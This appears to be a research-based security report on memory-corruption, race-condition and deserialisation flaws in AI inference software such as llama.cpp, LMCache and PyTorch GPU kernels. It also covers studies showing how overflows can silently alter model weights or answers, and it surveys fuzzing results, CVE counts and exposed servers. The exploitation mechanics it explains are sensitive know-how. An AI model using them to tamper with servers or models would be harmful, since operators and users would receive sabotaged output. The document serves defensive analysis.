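Tokarev and Itach presented flaws in llama.cpp's server at the security conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026. The flaws depend on timing between threads, the sequences of instructions that a program runs at the same time, and require no malformed data.

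The server has an optional setting that unloads the model after a period without requests. This frees memory for other models on a shared machine, or saves money on a rented one. The next request loads the model again. One thread manages the unloading while others handle requests, and the following sequence can occur:

| Step | Thread handling a request | Main thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that the model is loaded | Waits |
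| 2 | Reads and unpacks the request | Finds the server idle and releases the model's memory |
| 3 | Uses the old address of the model's vocabulary | Waits for a new request |

The request handler is written as if a model present in step 1 will still be there in step 3. A lock, which makes one thread wait for another, protects the check but not the work that follows it. In step 3, the handler therefore uses memory that has already been freed, which is called a use-after-free error.

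The faulty code has two CVE numbers because requests can reach it in two ways. CVE-2026-43631 covers the general case. NVD's *CVE-2026-43632 Detail* (2026) covers six functions, such as converting text to tokens, that bypass the server's normal queue. Tokarev and Itach consider the second flaw easier to trigger. Both have a severity score of 9.2.

The usual result would be a crash. The title of the official record for the first flaw, MITRE's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), refers to remote code execution (RCE), but the published demonstration did not achieve this. In about one in 100 attempts, the researchers got the server to read from an address they had chosen. To run their own code, they would have needed to defeat address randomisation, which they had not done.

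An attacker also needs the operator to have turned on automatic unloading, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* notes that the requests must arrive in the narrow window while the server is going to sleep. Waiting for a quiet period is easier on a server with few users.

The fix is to keep the model in memory until every request that uses it has finished, and to discard the old address when the model is unloaded. In Cyera's last published check, on June 1, llama.cpp build 9445 still had both flaws. The August CVE records don't list a corrected build. The project's build numbers have since risen by more than 3,000, so a later build may contain a fix, but a higher number doesn't prove that it does. Cyera advises operators to leave automatic unloading off on any server that accepts untrusted requests until they have verified a fix.

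A similar timing error affected Android apps. llama.cpp supplied sample code for running models on phones, and dozens of projects copied it. If a user closed a chat while the model was still working, one thread could release memory that another was using. Cyera's researchers exploited this to run code with the app's own permissions. The project removed the old sample in build 7446, but Cyera considers the problem only partly fixed because the replacement still does not lock some shared data. Removing the sample also did not fix apps that already contained a copy. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, therefore advises organisations to look for llama.cpp inside other applications as well as on their servers.

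The rest of Cyera's ten findings include more familiar errors, such as an out-of-bounds read when restoring a saved state, which the developers have fixed. Five flaws were still open in June, including an unchecked multiplication in a function that reserves memory for a batch of tokens. Cyera had reported a flaw in that function in July 2025, and the project closed the report the following January without a fix.

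### Messages between machines that share a model

Some models are too large for one computer, so llama.cpp can spread the work over several machines, each running a remote procedure call (RPC) server. A remote procedure call lets one program have another carry out an operation. llama.cpp uses these calls to reserve memory, copy tensors and run calculations on the other machines.

These messages are more dangerous than a chat request because they refer directly to locations in the receiving machine's memory. The server has to confirm that each location lies inside a buffer that the client is allowed to use. CVE-2026-137567, published on November 26, 2026, is a flaw in this check. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped the check if the destination of a copy was a tensor with zero elements. An empty tensor takes up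 no memory, but the server still carried out the copy, which could write to memory outside the buffer.

Address randomisation offers little protection here because a client can ask the server where its buffers are as a normal part of the protocol, according to the record reproduced in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026). An attacker could use the flaw to crash the server or run code on it without logging in.

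The flaw affects builds 11450 to 12657, and only on machines where the RPC server has been started. People who run llama.cpp on a single computer normally have no reason to start it. Build 12658 fixed the flaw two days before the announcement. The severity score is 9.3 on the current CVSS scale and 9.8 on the older one, but neither score reflects how few users run this component.

NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes an earlier flaw in the same component, where a zero also caused the code to skip checks. The server skipped all its bounds checks if a tensor's buffer field was 0, until build 8492 fixed the problem. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes another flaw, which build 8585 fixed. The server saved a calculation to repeat later, but a client could free the memory that the calculation used before requesting the repeat.

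Builds before 11450 did not have the November flaw, so new code introduced it after both of those repairs. According to an independent analysis cited by Faisal, it was the third critical flaw in the RPC server in about five weeks. With the two earlier ones, that makes at least five serious flaws in 2026.

llama.cpp's developers do not present the component as safe. Their documentation calls it "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. vLLM has a comparable restriction. It uses PyTorch's distributed features for some of the traffic between machines, and the documentation of vLLM warns that these are for internal communication only.

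Such designs assume that every machine on the internal network is trustworthy. That can be reasonable for a few computers connected only to each other, but a large company's internal network may include thousands of laptops and office devices. An intruder who takes over any of them can send messages to any RPC server that device can reach. Isolation and authentication can reduce this risk, but the bounds check is still necessary because an attacker may take over a legitimate machine in the group.

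### Running code without a memory error

A message between servers can also let an attacker run code even when every read and write stays inside the right buffer. One example is LMCache, an open-source program that speeds up servers such as vLLM by storing intermediate results for reuse. It can run as a separate server that several vLLM processes share. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that this server unpacked one type of message with pickle, a Python format whose data can contain instructions to call functions.

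The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, is a case of unsafe deserialisation, which means rebuilding objects from bytes that can also make the program run the sender's code. LMCache unpacked the message before checking its type, so the sender's code could run before the server could reject the message. An attacker would need only one message and wouldn't have to guess a memory address or get the timing right. Protections such as stack canaries and address randomisation wouldn't stop the attack.

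As with pickle model files, the remedy is a data-only format or a restricted loader, such as the one PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* describes, which calls only approved functions. But restricting functions does not check the positions in a sparse tensor, so a server that accepts tensors from strangers must check those positions too.

The security company JFrog disclosed the LMCache flaw on October 7, 2026, with a severity score of 9.8. It affected every version from 0.3.9 to 0.5.5, the latest stable release at the time, and no fix was available. By default, the shared server accepts connections only from its own machine, but the project's example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, opens it to the network. In the official container images, LMCache runs as root, the account with full administrative rights inside the container.

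JFrog advised operators to make the server's port reachable only from the local machine or a trusted cluster network. A firewall reduces the number of computers that can connect, but any computer that can still connect can run code on the server.

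## Can a memory error change a model's answers without crashing it?

Researchers have used memory errors to change a model's answers without crashing it, in laboratory tests with both real flaws and flaws they planted. An overflow usually crashes a program when it damages something the program needs to keep running, such as an address. But much of an AI system's memory holds weights and other numerical data, and a wrong value there rarely stops a calculation.

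Take a tiny classifier that describes each picture with two numbers and has two weights for each label. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and picks the label with the higher score. For a picture described by the numbers 2 and 1:

| Last "dog" weight | "Cat" score | "Dog" score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (correct) | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3 | 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.0 | Cat |
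| Overwritten with 100 | 1.3 | 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 100 = 100.8 | Dog |
| Overwritten with 0 | 1.3 | 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0 = 0.8 | Cat |

The program finishes normally in all three cases. With a weight of 100, it will call almost any picture with a positive second number a dog, no matter who sends it. A weight of 0 leaves this answer unchanged, so the harm depends on the value an attacker manages to write. An attacker could also change the input before it reaches the model, or the answer before it goes out, without changing the weights.

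### Making a wrong answer look like a crash

Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, argued that bugs in machine-learning software allow "strictly more powerful" attacks than crafted inputs alone. An adversarial example normally affects only the answer to that one input, but a memory error can also change the data that the program holds about other people's inputs. The claim is right about what an attacker can achieve, since someone with a usable bug can still send adversarial examples. But unlike adversarial examples, which work on correct software, attacks that rely on a bug stop working once the developers fix it.

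Bugs that produce wrong answers are hard to find. The usual method, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and records the ones that crash it, so it misses inputs that only produce a wrong answer.

Stevens and colleagues got round this with a technique they named steered fuzzing. They started with a photograph in which OpenCV, the image library that vLLM later used for video, correctly found a face. They changed the test program to exit quietly if it crashed while reading an image, which hid ordinary crashes from the fuzzer. Then they added a line that deliberately crashed the program whenever it found no face, so that an unmodified fuzzer would search for images that made OpenCV miss the face.

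After 10.1 million variations, the fuzzer produced a photograph that Google Photos displayed properly but OpenCV garbled. OpenCV's face detector found no faces in the garbled picture. The method worked in all five trials and did not depend on what the detector had learned.

The researchers found seven bugs in total, one of them by reading the code of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning.

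| Software | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Memory corruption | Code execution |
| OpenCV | Memory corruption | Crash |
| OpenCV | Inconsistent display of valid images | Missed faces |
| libarchive, which Malheur uses to open archives | Memory corruption | Code execution |
| Malheur | Memory corruption | Files sorted into the wrong groups |
| Malheur | Rounding | None that the researchers could exploit |
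| scikit-learn | Rounding | Wrong predictions |

Only one of the four memory errors directly changed answers. It was in Malheur, a tool that sorts malicious programs into families. Malheur turns the report on each program into a row of numbers and groups similar rows. A damaged archive could make it write past the end of a buffer and into those rows, including rows for files that other people had submitted. A malware author could use this to hide a new program among unrelated ones. The missed face did not come from a memory error.

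Stevens and colleagues demonstrated the Malheur attack with address randomisation switched off. With it on, an attacker would probably need a separate information leak to find the rows in memory. Updates to Malheur and libarchive in 2016 blocked this attack by rejecting damaged archives.

Filtering out bad files helps more against crashes than against wrong answers. Checking whether another image library could open each file stopped all but seven of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV. The photographs with the missing faces passed the same check because they were valid images.

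The three bugs that allowed code execution or a crash in OpenCV and libarchive received CVE numbers, but the bugs that only led to wrong answers did not, even though one of them was a memory error. Developers also declined to fix many of the wrong-answer bugs. A count of CVE records will therefore miss some of the software faults that change a model's answers.

### From a malformed image to a chosen label

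Xiao and colleagues suggested that an attacker could overwrite a classifier's finished label, or redirect the program so that it skips part of the model or runs the parts in a different order. They wrote that the bugs they found could "potentially" change answers in these ways, but they did not report a changed label.

OpenCV set aside 1,024 bytes for the colour table of a BMP image, enough for 256 colours at 4 bytes each, but it took the number of colours from the file. An image that declared 300 colours would need 1,200 bytes and overwrite 176 bytes of other data. The researchers used a malformed image to obtain a remote shell, a command line on someone else's machine, through a sample classifier written for Caffe. An attacker with that much control could change any label the classifier produced. OpenCV's developers patched the flaw by limiting the size.

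Xiao and colleagues also explain why standard fuzzing is poorly suited to the model itself. Many fuzzers look for inputs that make a program take a new path through its code. Nearly every image passes through a model's layers in the same order, so trying another image rarely reveals a new path. An image reader has many more branches, one for each format and setting, which may be partly why so many of the known flaws are there.

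In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of platform vulnerabilities in AI systems*, Kim (2020) used a memory-safety flaw in a third-party library to attack the Microsoft Cognitive Toolkit, a framework comparable to TensorFlow. The attack caused targeted misclassification, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives. This is better evidence for the danger than an attack that opens a shell or crashes the program, because it shows an attacker getting a specific false answer out of a real framework. The attack was a proof of concept and did not target a public service.

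### How GPU memory is arranged

The flaws in image readers and archive tools affect code that runs on the main processor (CPU). A model's arithmetic usually runs on a GPU, where memory works differently. Programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++, mostly use three kinds of GPU memory.

| Memory | Location | Threads meant to have access | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | The GPU's main memory chips | All threads in the program | Weights, inputs and results |
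| Local | The same chips | One thread | That thread's own variables |
| Shared | Inside the processor | One block of threads | Data that the block uses often |

A block is a group of GPU threads that can work together. A kernel started with 8 blocks of 32 threads runs 256 threads. Each thread has its own local memory, and the threads in each block also use one area of shared memory.

Servers normally keep the weights in global memory between requests, because reloading them each time would make every answer slower. If an overflow changes a weight, the model keeps using the wrong value for every user until someone reloads the weights.

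Nvidia does not publish all the details, so Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) worked out many of the missing ones by experiment in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*. They found that the three areas are less separate than they look. Each item in local memory has one address that works only for the thread that owns it and another that works for any thread in the program. A kernel that writes past the end of a buffer in global memory can therefore overwrite another thread's private variables.

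The memory layout also affects which data a stray write changes. Suppose each of 32 threads has an array of ten 4-byte numbers. A CPU stores each thread's numbers one after another. The GPU stores all 32 threads' first numbers together, which takes up 128 bytes, and then all their second numbers. Thread 0's second number is therefore 128 bytes after its first, and a write meant for the first that lands 4 bytes too far along changes thread 1's data instead.

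How far an overflow can reach depends partly on which instructions the compiler chooses when it translates the programmer's code for the GPU. Some instructions work only on local memory or only on shared memory, and an overflow through one of these stays in that area. General-purpose instructions accept a full address and can reach local, shared and global memory. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the compiler preferred the restricted instructions for local memory, which limits the damage from an overflow that begins there.

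A bigger difference from CPUs is that the Nvidia GPUs in the study lacked basic protection. They would run data as if it were instructions, and they let a program overwrite its own code. CPUs have long had settings to prevent both. The GPUs had a setting to make an area of memory read-only, but Nvidia's driver left it off, even for code.

### From an early warning to damaged models

Early research gave less reason for concern. In *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA*, Miele (2015) used an overflow on an Nvidia GTX Titan Black to replace the address of a function, which made the GPU run a different function that the program had reserved for administrators. But Miele could not get the GPU to run instructions hidden in the input, and concluded that the GPU kept code and data apart. Miele wrote that the analysis "does not expose any concrete threat", but warned that the problem could become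 critical if GPU computing spread and if GPUs and CPUs became closely integrated.

According to Guo and colleagues, Park and colleagues published the first attack on deep-learning frameworks through GPU memory in *Mind control attack* (2021). They found that a program could overwrite its own code on two older Nvidia cards, the GTX 950 and GTX 1050, and their attack reduced a model's predictions to random guessing. Like Miele before them, they believed that an overflow could not reach a function's return address on a GPU.

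Guo and colleagues found that this did not hold for newer hardware. They tested five GPUs, from the V100 to the RTX 4090, with drivers released between 2021 and 2024. On these GPUs, the compiler sometimes stores the return address in local memory, close enough to a thread's variables for an overflow to overwrite it. The researchers used this for code injection, in which the GPU runs instructions contained in the input, and for code reuse, in which it runs fragments of Nvidia's library code in an order the attacker chooses. The five GPUs did not include any from the Hopper generation, which Nvidia had already announced.

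They then attacked four image-recognition models on an A100 GPU, set up in a virtual machine as a cloud provider might. The attacker was an ordinary remote user who knew where the weights were in memory. The attacker sent an input larger than the model expected, which overflowed a buffer in a GPU kernel. The attack then changed weights in the model's first layer, so other users who later sent normal pictures got answers from a damaged model.

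The table gives each model's accuracy before the attack and after changes to 10% or all of its first-layer weights.

| Model | Before | Injection, 10% | Injection, all | Reuse, 10% | Reuse, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 87.14% | 10.83% |
| VGG-19 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 9.66% | 74.90% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.97% | 58.21% | 44.35% | 84.93% | 65.33% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.64% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 92.78% | 88.54% |

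ResNet-18 and VGG-19 chose among ten categories, so guessing would give about 10%. A model would score exactly 10.00% if it gave the same label to every picture in a test with equal numbers of each category. The result therefore fits the toy classifier that calls everything a dog, although the researchers don't report which labels the model gave. The other two models had 1,000 categories, and the Vision Transformer's 0.09% is close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

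The attacks had such different effects because they wrote different values. With code injection, the researchers could choose any value and picked a large one, since most weights are small. With code reuse, they could choose which weights to change but not the new value, which happened to be small. Guo and colleagues describe accuracy as "largely unaffected" by code reuse, which is fair for the Vision Transformer, but VGG-19 lost nearly nine percentage points when only a tenth of the weights changed.

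They also tested three small language models from Google's Flan-T5 family on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where random guessing scores about 25%. Code injection lowered the models' accuracy to the level of guessing. Code reuse lowered the largest model's score from 42.0% to 35.0% when it changed all the targeted weights. The smallest model scored only 29.5% before the attack, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Current models are far larger and more capable, so the size of these drops may not carry over to them, although their weights are also stored as numbers in GPU memory.

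The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers planted the overflow themselves. They did not know of a usable overflow in PyTorch or similar frameworks and were not trying to find one. They cite an earlier study of 175 GPU programs that found 13 overflows in 7 of them, some very similar to the planted one, but those programs came from benchmark collections, not inference servers. Address randomisation also had no effect in the experiment, because Nvidia's technology for sharing a GPU between virtual machines did not support it.

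The results are also closer to sabotage than to deception, because an operator who regularly tests a model with known questions would soon notice that its accuracy had fallen to 10%. A change that affected only a few questions would be harder to notice, but Guo and colleagues did not attempt one. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a stealthier kind of sabotage that uses Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory chips by physically disturbing them. The attack changes a single instruction in Nvidia's matrix library and leaves the weights intact, because integrity checks can easily detect altered weights.

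### Would ordinary protections be enough?

Guo and colleagues told Nvidia about their findings in October 2023. They showed that the unused read-only setting works, so the driver could use it to protect code. Stopping the GPU from running data as code would take more than using an existing setting, because Nvidia's published format for its memory tables doesn't include one for this.

In *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025) examined what an attacker could do if Nvidia added that protection. They assumed a GPU that cannot execute data, so an attacker would have to reuse existing code. They found 278 usable fragments in the library code that accompanies every CUDA program, compared with the 52 that Guo and colleagues had identified. By combining these fragments, an attacker could perform any computation, limited mainly by the available memory. Non-executable memory would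 therefore block the code injection that did the most damage to the four image models, but a sufficiently skilled attacker might get the same control over the weights through code reuse.

Nvidia's compiler can also add stack canaries, random numbers that reveal an overflow before a function returns. Roels and colleagues found that the compiler leaves canaries out of functions that have no buffer larger than 40 bytes, and took over a program through one of these functions.

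The other weakness is that a wrong guess fails the check and stops the GPU kernel, but the main program on the CPU keeps running and starts the next kernel with the same canary. The canary has seven random bytes, which gives 256⁷, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values. But an attacker who can overwrite one byte at a time can test each byte separately, and needs at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts. Roels and colleagues recommend a new canary for each kernel, which would stop this byte-by-byte search from working, with little loss of speed.

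Guo and colleagues found Nvidia's library code at a fixed address even with address randomisation on, while Roels and colleagues later found that the address changed. Roels and colleagues used a newer driver, so Nvidia may have improved the randomisation in the meantime. The improvement would be modest, because all the code moves by the same distance and an attacker who learns one address can work out the rest.

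Roels and colleagues also assumed that a GPU kernel had a memory error that user input could trigger. They showed that such an error is more dangerous than it seemed in 2024, but not that one is more likely to exist. They did not use such an error to change a model's answers.

### When GPU code can reach the rest of the computer

In older CUDA programs, the CPU copies data to the GPU and later copies the results back. The GPU code cannot access main memory directly, so an overflow in that code can damage only GPU memory. A newer feature of Linux and Nvidia's drivers, Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), lets GPU code use main memory directly, which removes the need for copying. Miele had warned about this kind of close integration.

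*GHost in the Shell*, a 2026 security conference paper by Roh, Choi and colleagues, showed that heterogeneous memory management (HMM) can let an attacker use a flaw in a GPU kernel to take control of the main program. HMM is on by default in Nvidia's open-source driver from version 535 if the CUDA and Linux versions are recent enough, so it also affects programs whose developers never intended to use it.

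The researchers added a vulnerable kernel to PyTorch that copied an input into a 16-byte buffer without checking its length. An overlong input let them run their own code on the GPU. That code searched main memory and replaced an address that the CPU would use later, which made the main program run commands of their choice. Address randomisation did not stop them, because Nvidia's runtime library always put one region of memory in the same place, and they could use information there to find the addresses of everything else.

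An attacker with this kind of access can change an answer without damaging the weights. The main program on an inference server handles the prompts and the finished text, so the attacker could rewrite one customer's answer there. An accuracy test would find nothing wrong with the model because it would be unchanged. Roh and colleagues did not try this, but running commands inside the main program is harder than editing text it already holds.

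They reported the problem to Nvidia in June 2025 and built a defence called SHELL, which lets GPU code reach only the parts of main memory that the program has deliberately shared with it. SHELL blocked their attacks and made a climate-data program run 0.9% slower. Operators can also turn HMM off, though this makes more work for programmers who rely on it. Neither measure stops an attacker's code from running on the GPU. An attack on the weights like the one by Guo and colleagues would still work, because the weights are normally in the GPU's own memory.

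### Has anyone changed a deployed model's answers?

None of these studies altered the answers of a model in public use. In test set-ups, Kim exploited a flaw in a real library to get a chosen label, and Stevens and colleagues used a real flaw in Malheur to change its groupings. On GPUs, Guo and colleagues damaged real models and Roh and colleagues took over a real framework, but both teams had to add the vulnerable code first. The studies have yet to show a flaw in a widely used GPU kernel that a remote user can trigger and control.

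Such a flaw is plausible. Roh and colleagues cite public reports of out-of-bounds memory access in GPU libraries, including one from 2025 about a PyTorch operation. However, an illegal access found by a developer does not by itself make an attack possible, since a remote user may be unable to cause it or choose what it overwrites.

An attacker may be able to change a model's answers without a GPU flaw. The sparse-tensor flaw in vLLM let a client write a chosen value at a chosen position outside a buffer in the server's memory. In principle, an attacker who knows where data is stored could use this to change it without causing a crash. The published advisories list crashes and code execution as risks, but not altered answers.

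The closest evidence from current inference servers comes from fuzzing vLLM and SGLang, which revealed silent contamination between requests. Nobody had planted the bugs, but they appeared only in tests, and not all of them were memory errors.

The lack of known incidents is weak evidence that this is rare. A crash leaves a record and interrupts the service, so someone usually investigates. A wrong answer from a language model looks like the mistakes such models make anyway, so the operator has no particular reason to suspect the server's memory. Comparing the weights in GPU memory with the original file would expose an attack like the one by Guo and colleagues, but not a change made to an answer after the model produced it.

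## How common are these flaws, and are they exploited?

Memory errors in AI software are easy to find, but there is very little evidence so far that attackers use them against AI servers. Nobody can count the errors directly, because most stay hidden until someone looks in the right place. Testing tools reveal errors in particular programs, CVE records list reported ones, and internet scans estimate how many servers an attacker could reach. Evidence of actual attacks comes mainly from incident reports and decoy servers.

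### What testing tools find

*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) described a fuzzer for TensorFlow and PyTorch. The fuzzer tested the frameworks' kernels, which can run on the CPU as well as the GPU, by feeding them data of the right type but with awkward values, such as tensors with random dimensions or extremely large numbers. When a kernel crashed, the fuzzer tried to write a short Python program that caused the same crash, to prove that someone using the framework normally could trigger it.

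IvySyn tested 1,159 kernels, crashed 184 of them and reproduced 135 of the crashes from Python. As a result, developers fixed 61 vulnerabilities and assigned 39 CVE numbers. But most of the 135 crashes were not serious memory errors. In 56 cases TensorFlow stopped itself after an internal check failed, and another 20 were arithmetic faults such as division by zero. The remaining 59 were invalid memory accesses. The researchers analysed 55 of these and found 27 serious errors (22 reads and 5 writes) and 28 that involved a null pointer, an empty address that normally just crashes the program. Of the 39 CVE numbers, 22 went to cases where TensorFlow had stopped itself.

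The other four invalid accesses were in GPU kernels, which the researchers' error checker could not analyse. In *GPU-Fuzz*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for errors of this kind. Their co-author Yanan Guo led the 2024 experiments that damaged models through a planted GPU overflow.

GPU-Fuzz varies the settings of an operation while keeping them valid. One example is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across a picture. Its settings include the padding added around the picture, the spacing between grid points (dilation) and the distance the grid moves each time (stride). The output size is:

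(input size + 2 × padding − dilation × (grid size − 1) − 1) ÷ stride + 1

With an input size of 128, a grid size of 5 and all the other settings at 1, this gives (128 + 2 − 4 − 1) ÷ 1 + 1 = 126. The researchers took 45 rules like this from the frameworks' documentation. A constraint solver, a program that finds numbers to satisfy a set of equations, then generated a series of valid combinations, and GPU-Fuzz excluded values it had already tried. Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer checked each run for bad memory accesses.

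The tool found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. Developers confirmed or fixed 12 of them. Seven were memory access violations, six in PyTorch and one in TensorFlow. Five of those in PyTorch were silent, meaning the program carried on without reporting a problem, and four of these were bad writes. Another PyTorch error had a cause much like those in GGUF loaders. The code counted a tensor's elements in 64 bits, then cut the count to 32 bits before deciding how many GPU threads to start.

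Li and colleagues also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, an established fuzzer that generates whole neural networks. Each tool tested PyTorch in five four-hour runs. NNSmith reported an average of 296 bugs per run, nearly all of them numerical mismatches and none memory errors. GPU-Fuzz reported 106, of which 26 were memory errors and the rest bad configurations. The 26 presumably include many repeats, since the whole project found only seven distinct memory violations. The comparison is still good evidence that extensive testing of one kind can miss a framework's memory errors.

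The attack experiments had to add a vulnerable GPU kernel, but these results show that PyTorch had out-of-bounds writes of its own, at least in version 2.3.1, the fairly old release that Li and colleagues tested. However, whoever builds a model normally chooses settings such as the stride, so a person who only sends it pictures usually could not trigger these errors. Li and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack.

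GPU errors are hard to detect even when an input triggers them, because GPUs often report them late or not at all. *CuFuzz* (Singh, Na and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by translating CUDA programs into CPU code, where better error checkers exist. Each block of GPU threads becomes one CPU thread that does the block's work in a loop. If the program accesses memory in a regular pattern, CuFuzz runs only the first and last threads and blocks, since an overflow is most likely to show up at the edges. Shortcuts like this made testing about 32 times faster on average.

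CuFuzz found 122 problems in 14 benchmark programs, none of which was an AI framework. Singh and colleagues call all of them security vulnerabilities, but 67 were hangs, in which the program stopped responding. Another 40 were crashes in the CPU part of the program, some caused by errors in handling command-line options. Only 15 were crashes in GPU kernels. These included out-of-bounds reads and writes in four programs, including one that performs matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model.

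Tests in the same paper suggest that the GPU-Fuzz count is a minimum. Singh and colleagues wrote 100 small programs with deliberate memory errors, and Compute Sanitizer, the checker GPU-Fuzz uses, caught 36. Compute Sanitizer places guard zones next to a buffer, so it detects a write that runs just past the end but can miss one that jumps over the guard zone. CuFuzz with its own checker caught 48.

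A tool can also look for bugs by reading code without running it. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, PHOENIX, that uses the language model GPT-5.4 to do this for PyTorch. PHOENIX starts from 40 past bug fixes and 16 general types of weakness. The model summarises each as a pattern and picks out a relevant part of PyTorch's code. It then traces how a tensor's shape, type and other properties pass between Python, C++ and CUDA, and looks for a place where one layer relies on a check that another never made.

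One of the bugs it found was a missing pair of brackets in a check on memory that several GPU processes share. The code should have divided the memory size by 4 × the number of processes, but without the brackets it divided by 4 and then multiplied by the number of processes. For 4,096 bytes and 8 processes, the correct limit is 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128 channels, but the faulty check allowed 8,192. The researchers submitted a patch.

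PHOENIX raised 36 alarms, and 31 were real bugs. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of the bugs and merged patches for 20. Two conventional code checkers raised 390 alarms between them, only one of which was real. The 31 bugs include inefficient code and faulty error messages as well as memory errors, and Yang and colleagues don't count the memory errors separately.

In the same study, two fuzzers guided by language models found 20 distinct bugs, only one of which was among PHOENIX's 31. This overlap can't support a reliable estimate of the total number of bugs, because the tools were partly searching for different kinds. If they had been searching for the same kinds, so little overlap would suggest that many more bugs remained.

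### What CVE counts measure

*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,049 weaknesses in the development history of five AI frameworks up to January 2023, about seven times the number of CVE records for the same software. The researchers used keywords to find likely security fixes, then two of the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

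| Framework | Weaknesses found | CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 407 |
| OpenCV | 563 | 35 |
| PyTorch | 217 | 1 |
| Caffe | 70 | 0 |
| Keras | 45 | 0 |

TensorFlow had 407 times as many CVE records as PyTorch, but only about ten times as many weaknesses and less than twice as much C and C++ code. Much of the difference in CVE records probably comes from reporting, because TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects that published its own security advisories. CVE counts are therefore probably a poor basis for choosing between frameworks.

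Lai and colleagues put 950 of the weaknesses, or 31%, in a group for poor control of resources. This group includes buffer overflows and use-after-free errors, but also faults such as code injection. Integer overflows are in another group. The share of memory errors could therefore be higher or lower than 31%.

More recent figures come from Trend Micro, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVE records in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. CVE records for all software rose by 17.9%. The researchers picked out the AI records with a keyword filter and a language model, so the total depends on what they counted as AI. More than half of their 6,086 records since 2018 concern GPUs and other AI hardware, a category that includes ordinary Nvidia drivers.

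They describe the flaws in that category as mainly memory corruption. Only 664 of the 6,086 records state a type of weakness, and memory errors are less prominent among them. The most common type, with 62 records, is cross-site scripting, in which a website runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. Integer overflow is tenth with 19, and no other memory error is in the top ten. GPU flaws are probably underrepresented among the 664, so neither set of figures reliably shows what share of flaws in AI software as a whole are memory errors.

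Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that memory errors account for 70% of vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Estimates like this for other software can't stand in for figures on AI applications, which contain much more Python and web code, where code injection and missing permission checks are more likely.

A rising count can also mean that more people are searching, so you can't tell from the count alone whether the code became less safe. AI-related records jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, but Girnus and colleagues call that rise "artificial" because it came from Google's audit of TensorFlow. They see the growth in 2025 as a real acceleration because it was spread across many products. But that same year, Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers to break into software, added a category for AI infrastructure, and Girnus and colleagues expect such attention to produce a surge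 of new findings.

### Which servers can strangers reach?

Most internet scans of AI servers have focused on Ollama, which is easy to recognise and has no built-in login. Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, published the results of one scan in *Ollama Drama*. It later worked with SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, on a much longer study, *Silent Brothers*. Trend Micro ran a separate count from September to mid-December 2025. Cyera gave a figure in May 2026 when it announced Bleeding Llama, the flaw that leaks a server's memory, but did not explain how it calculated the figure.

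| Source | Ollama servers counted | Result of a stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 10,600 | 1,500 answered a test question |
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 over 293 days | 23,000 formed a persistent core |
| Girnus and colleagues | Nearly 230,000 | More than 113,000 gave the expected reply to a status query |
| Cyera | About 300,000 | None given |

The larger scans count every server seen over several months, so their totals don't show how many were online at any one time. In the SentinelLABS scan, 36% of servers appeared only once, and 56% were on telecom networks of the kind that serve homes and offices. Home internet addresses often change, so the total may count some computers more than once.

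A server that strangers can reach is vulnerable to a particular flaw only if it runs an affected version and accepts the kind of request the attack needs. An operator might have installed the fix, or put another server in front of Ollama that blocks model uploads. For Bleeding Llama, however, the number of vulnerable servers may be closer than usual to the number of reachable ones. The newest version during Trend Micro's scan was 0.13, and the flaw was not fixed until 0.17.1, so all the genuine Ollama servers the scan found had the faulty code, although Cyera had not yet reported the flaw.

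The number of servers still vulnerable depends on how many operators have updated. Girnus and colleagues found that the average exposed server was about as old as the software it ran, which suggests that most operators install Ollama once and never update it. If that habit continued, many servers still have the flaw, but none of the four counts measured how many received the fix.

Internet scans also miss servers that are reachable only from a company's own network, although an intruder on that network could still attack them. Most private installations on laptops should not appear in any of these counts either, because Ollama's default setting blocks connections from other machines, as SentinelLABS and Trend Micro both confirm.

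### Confirmed attacks

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known public list of flaws that attackers have used, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. At least three of the listed flaws, none of them memory errors, are in Langflow, a program for building AI applications from ready-made parts.

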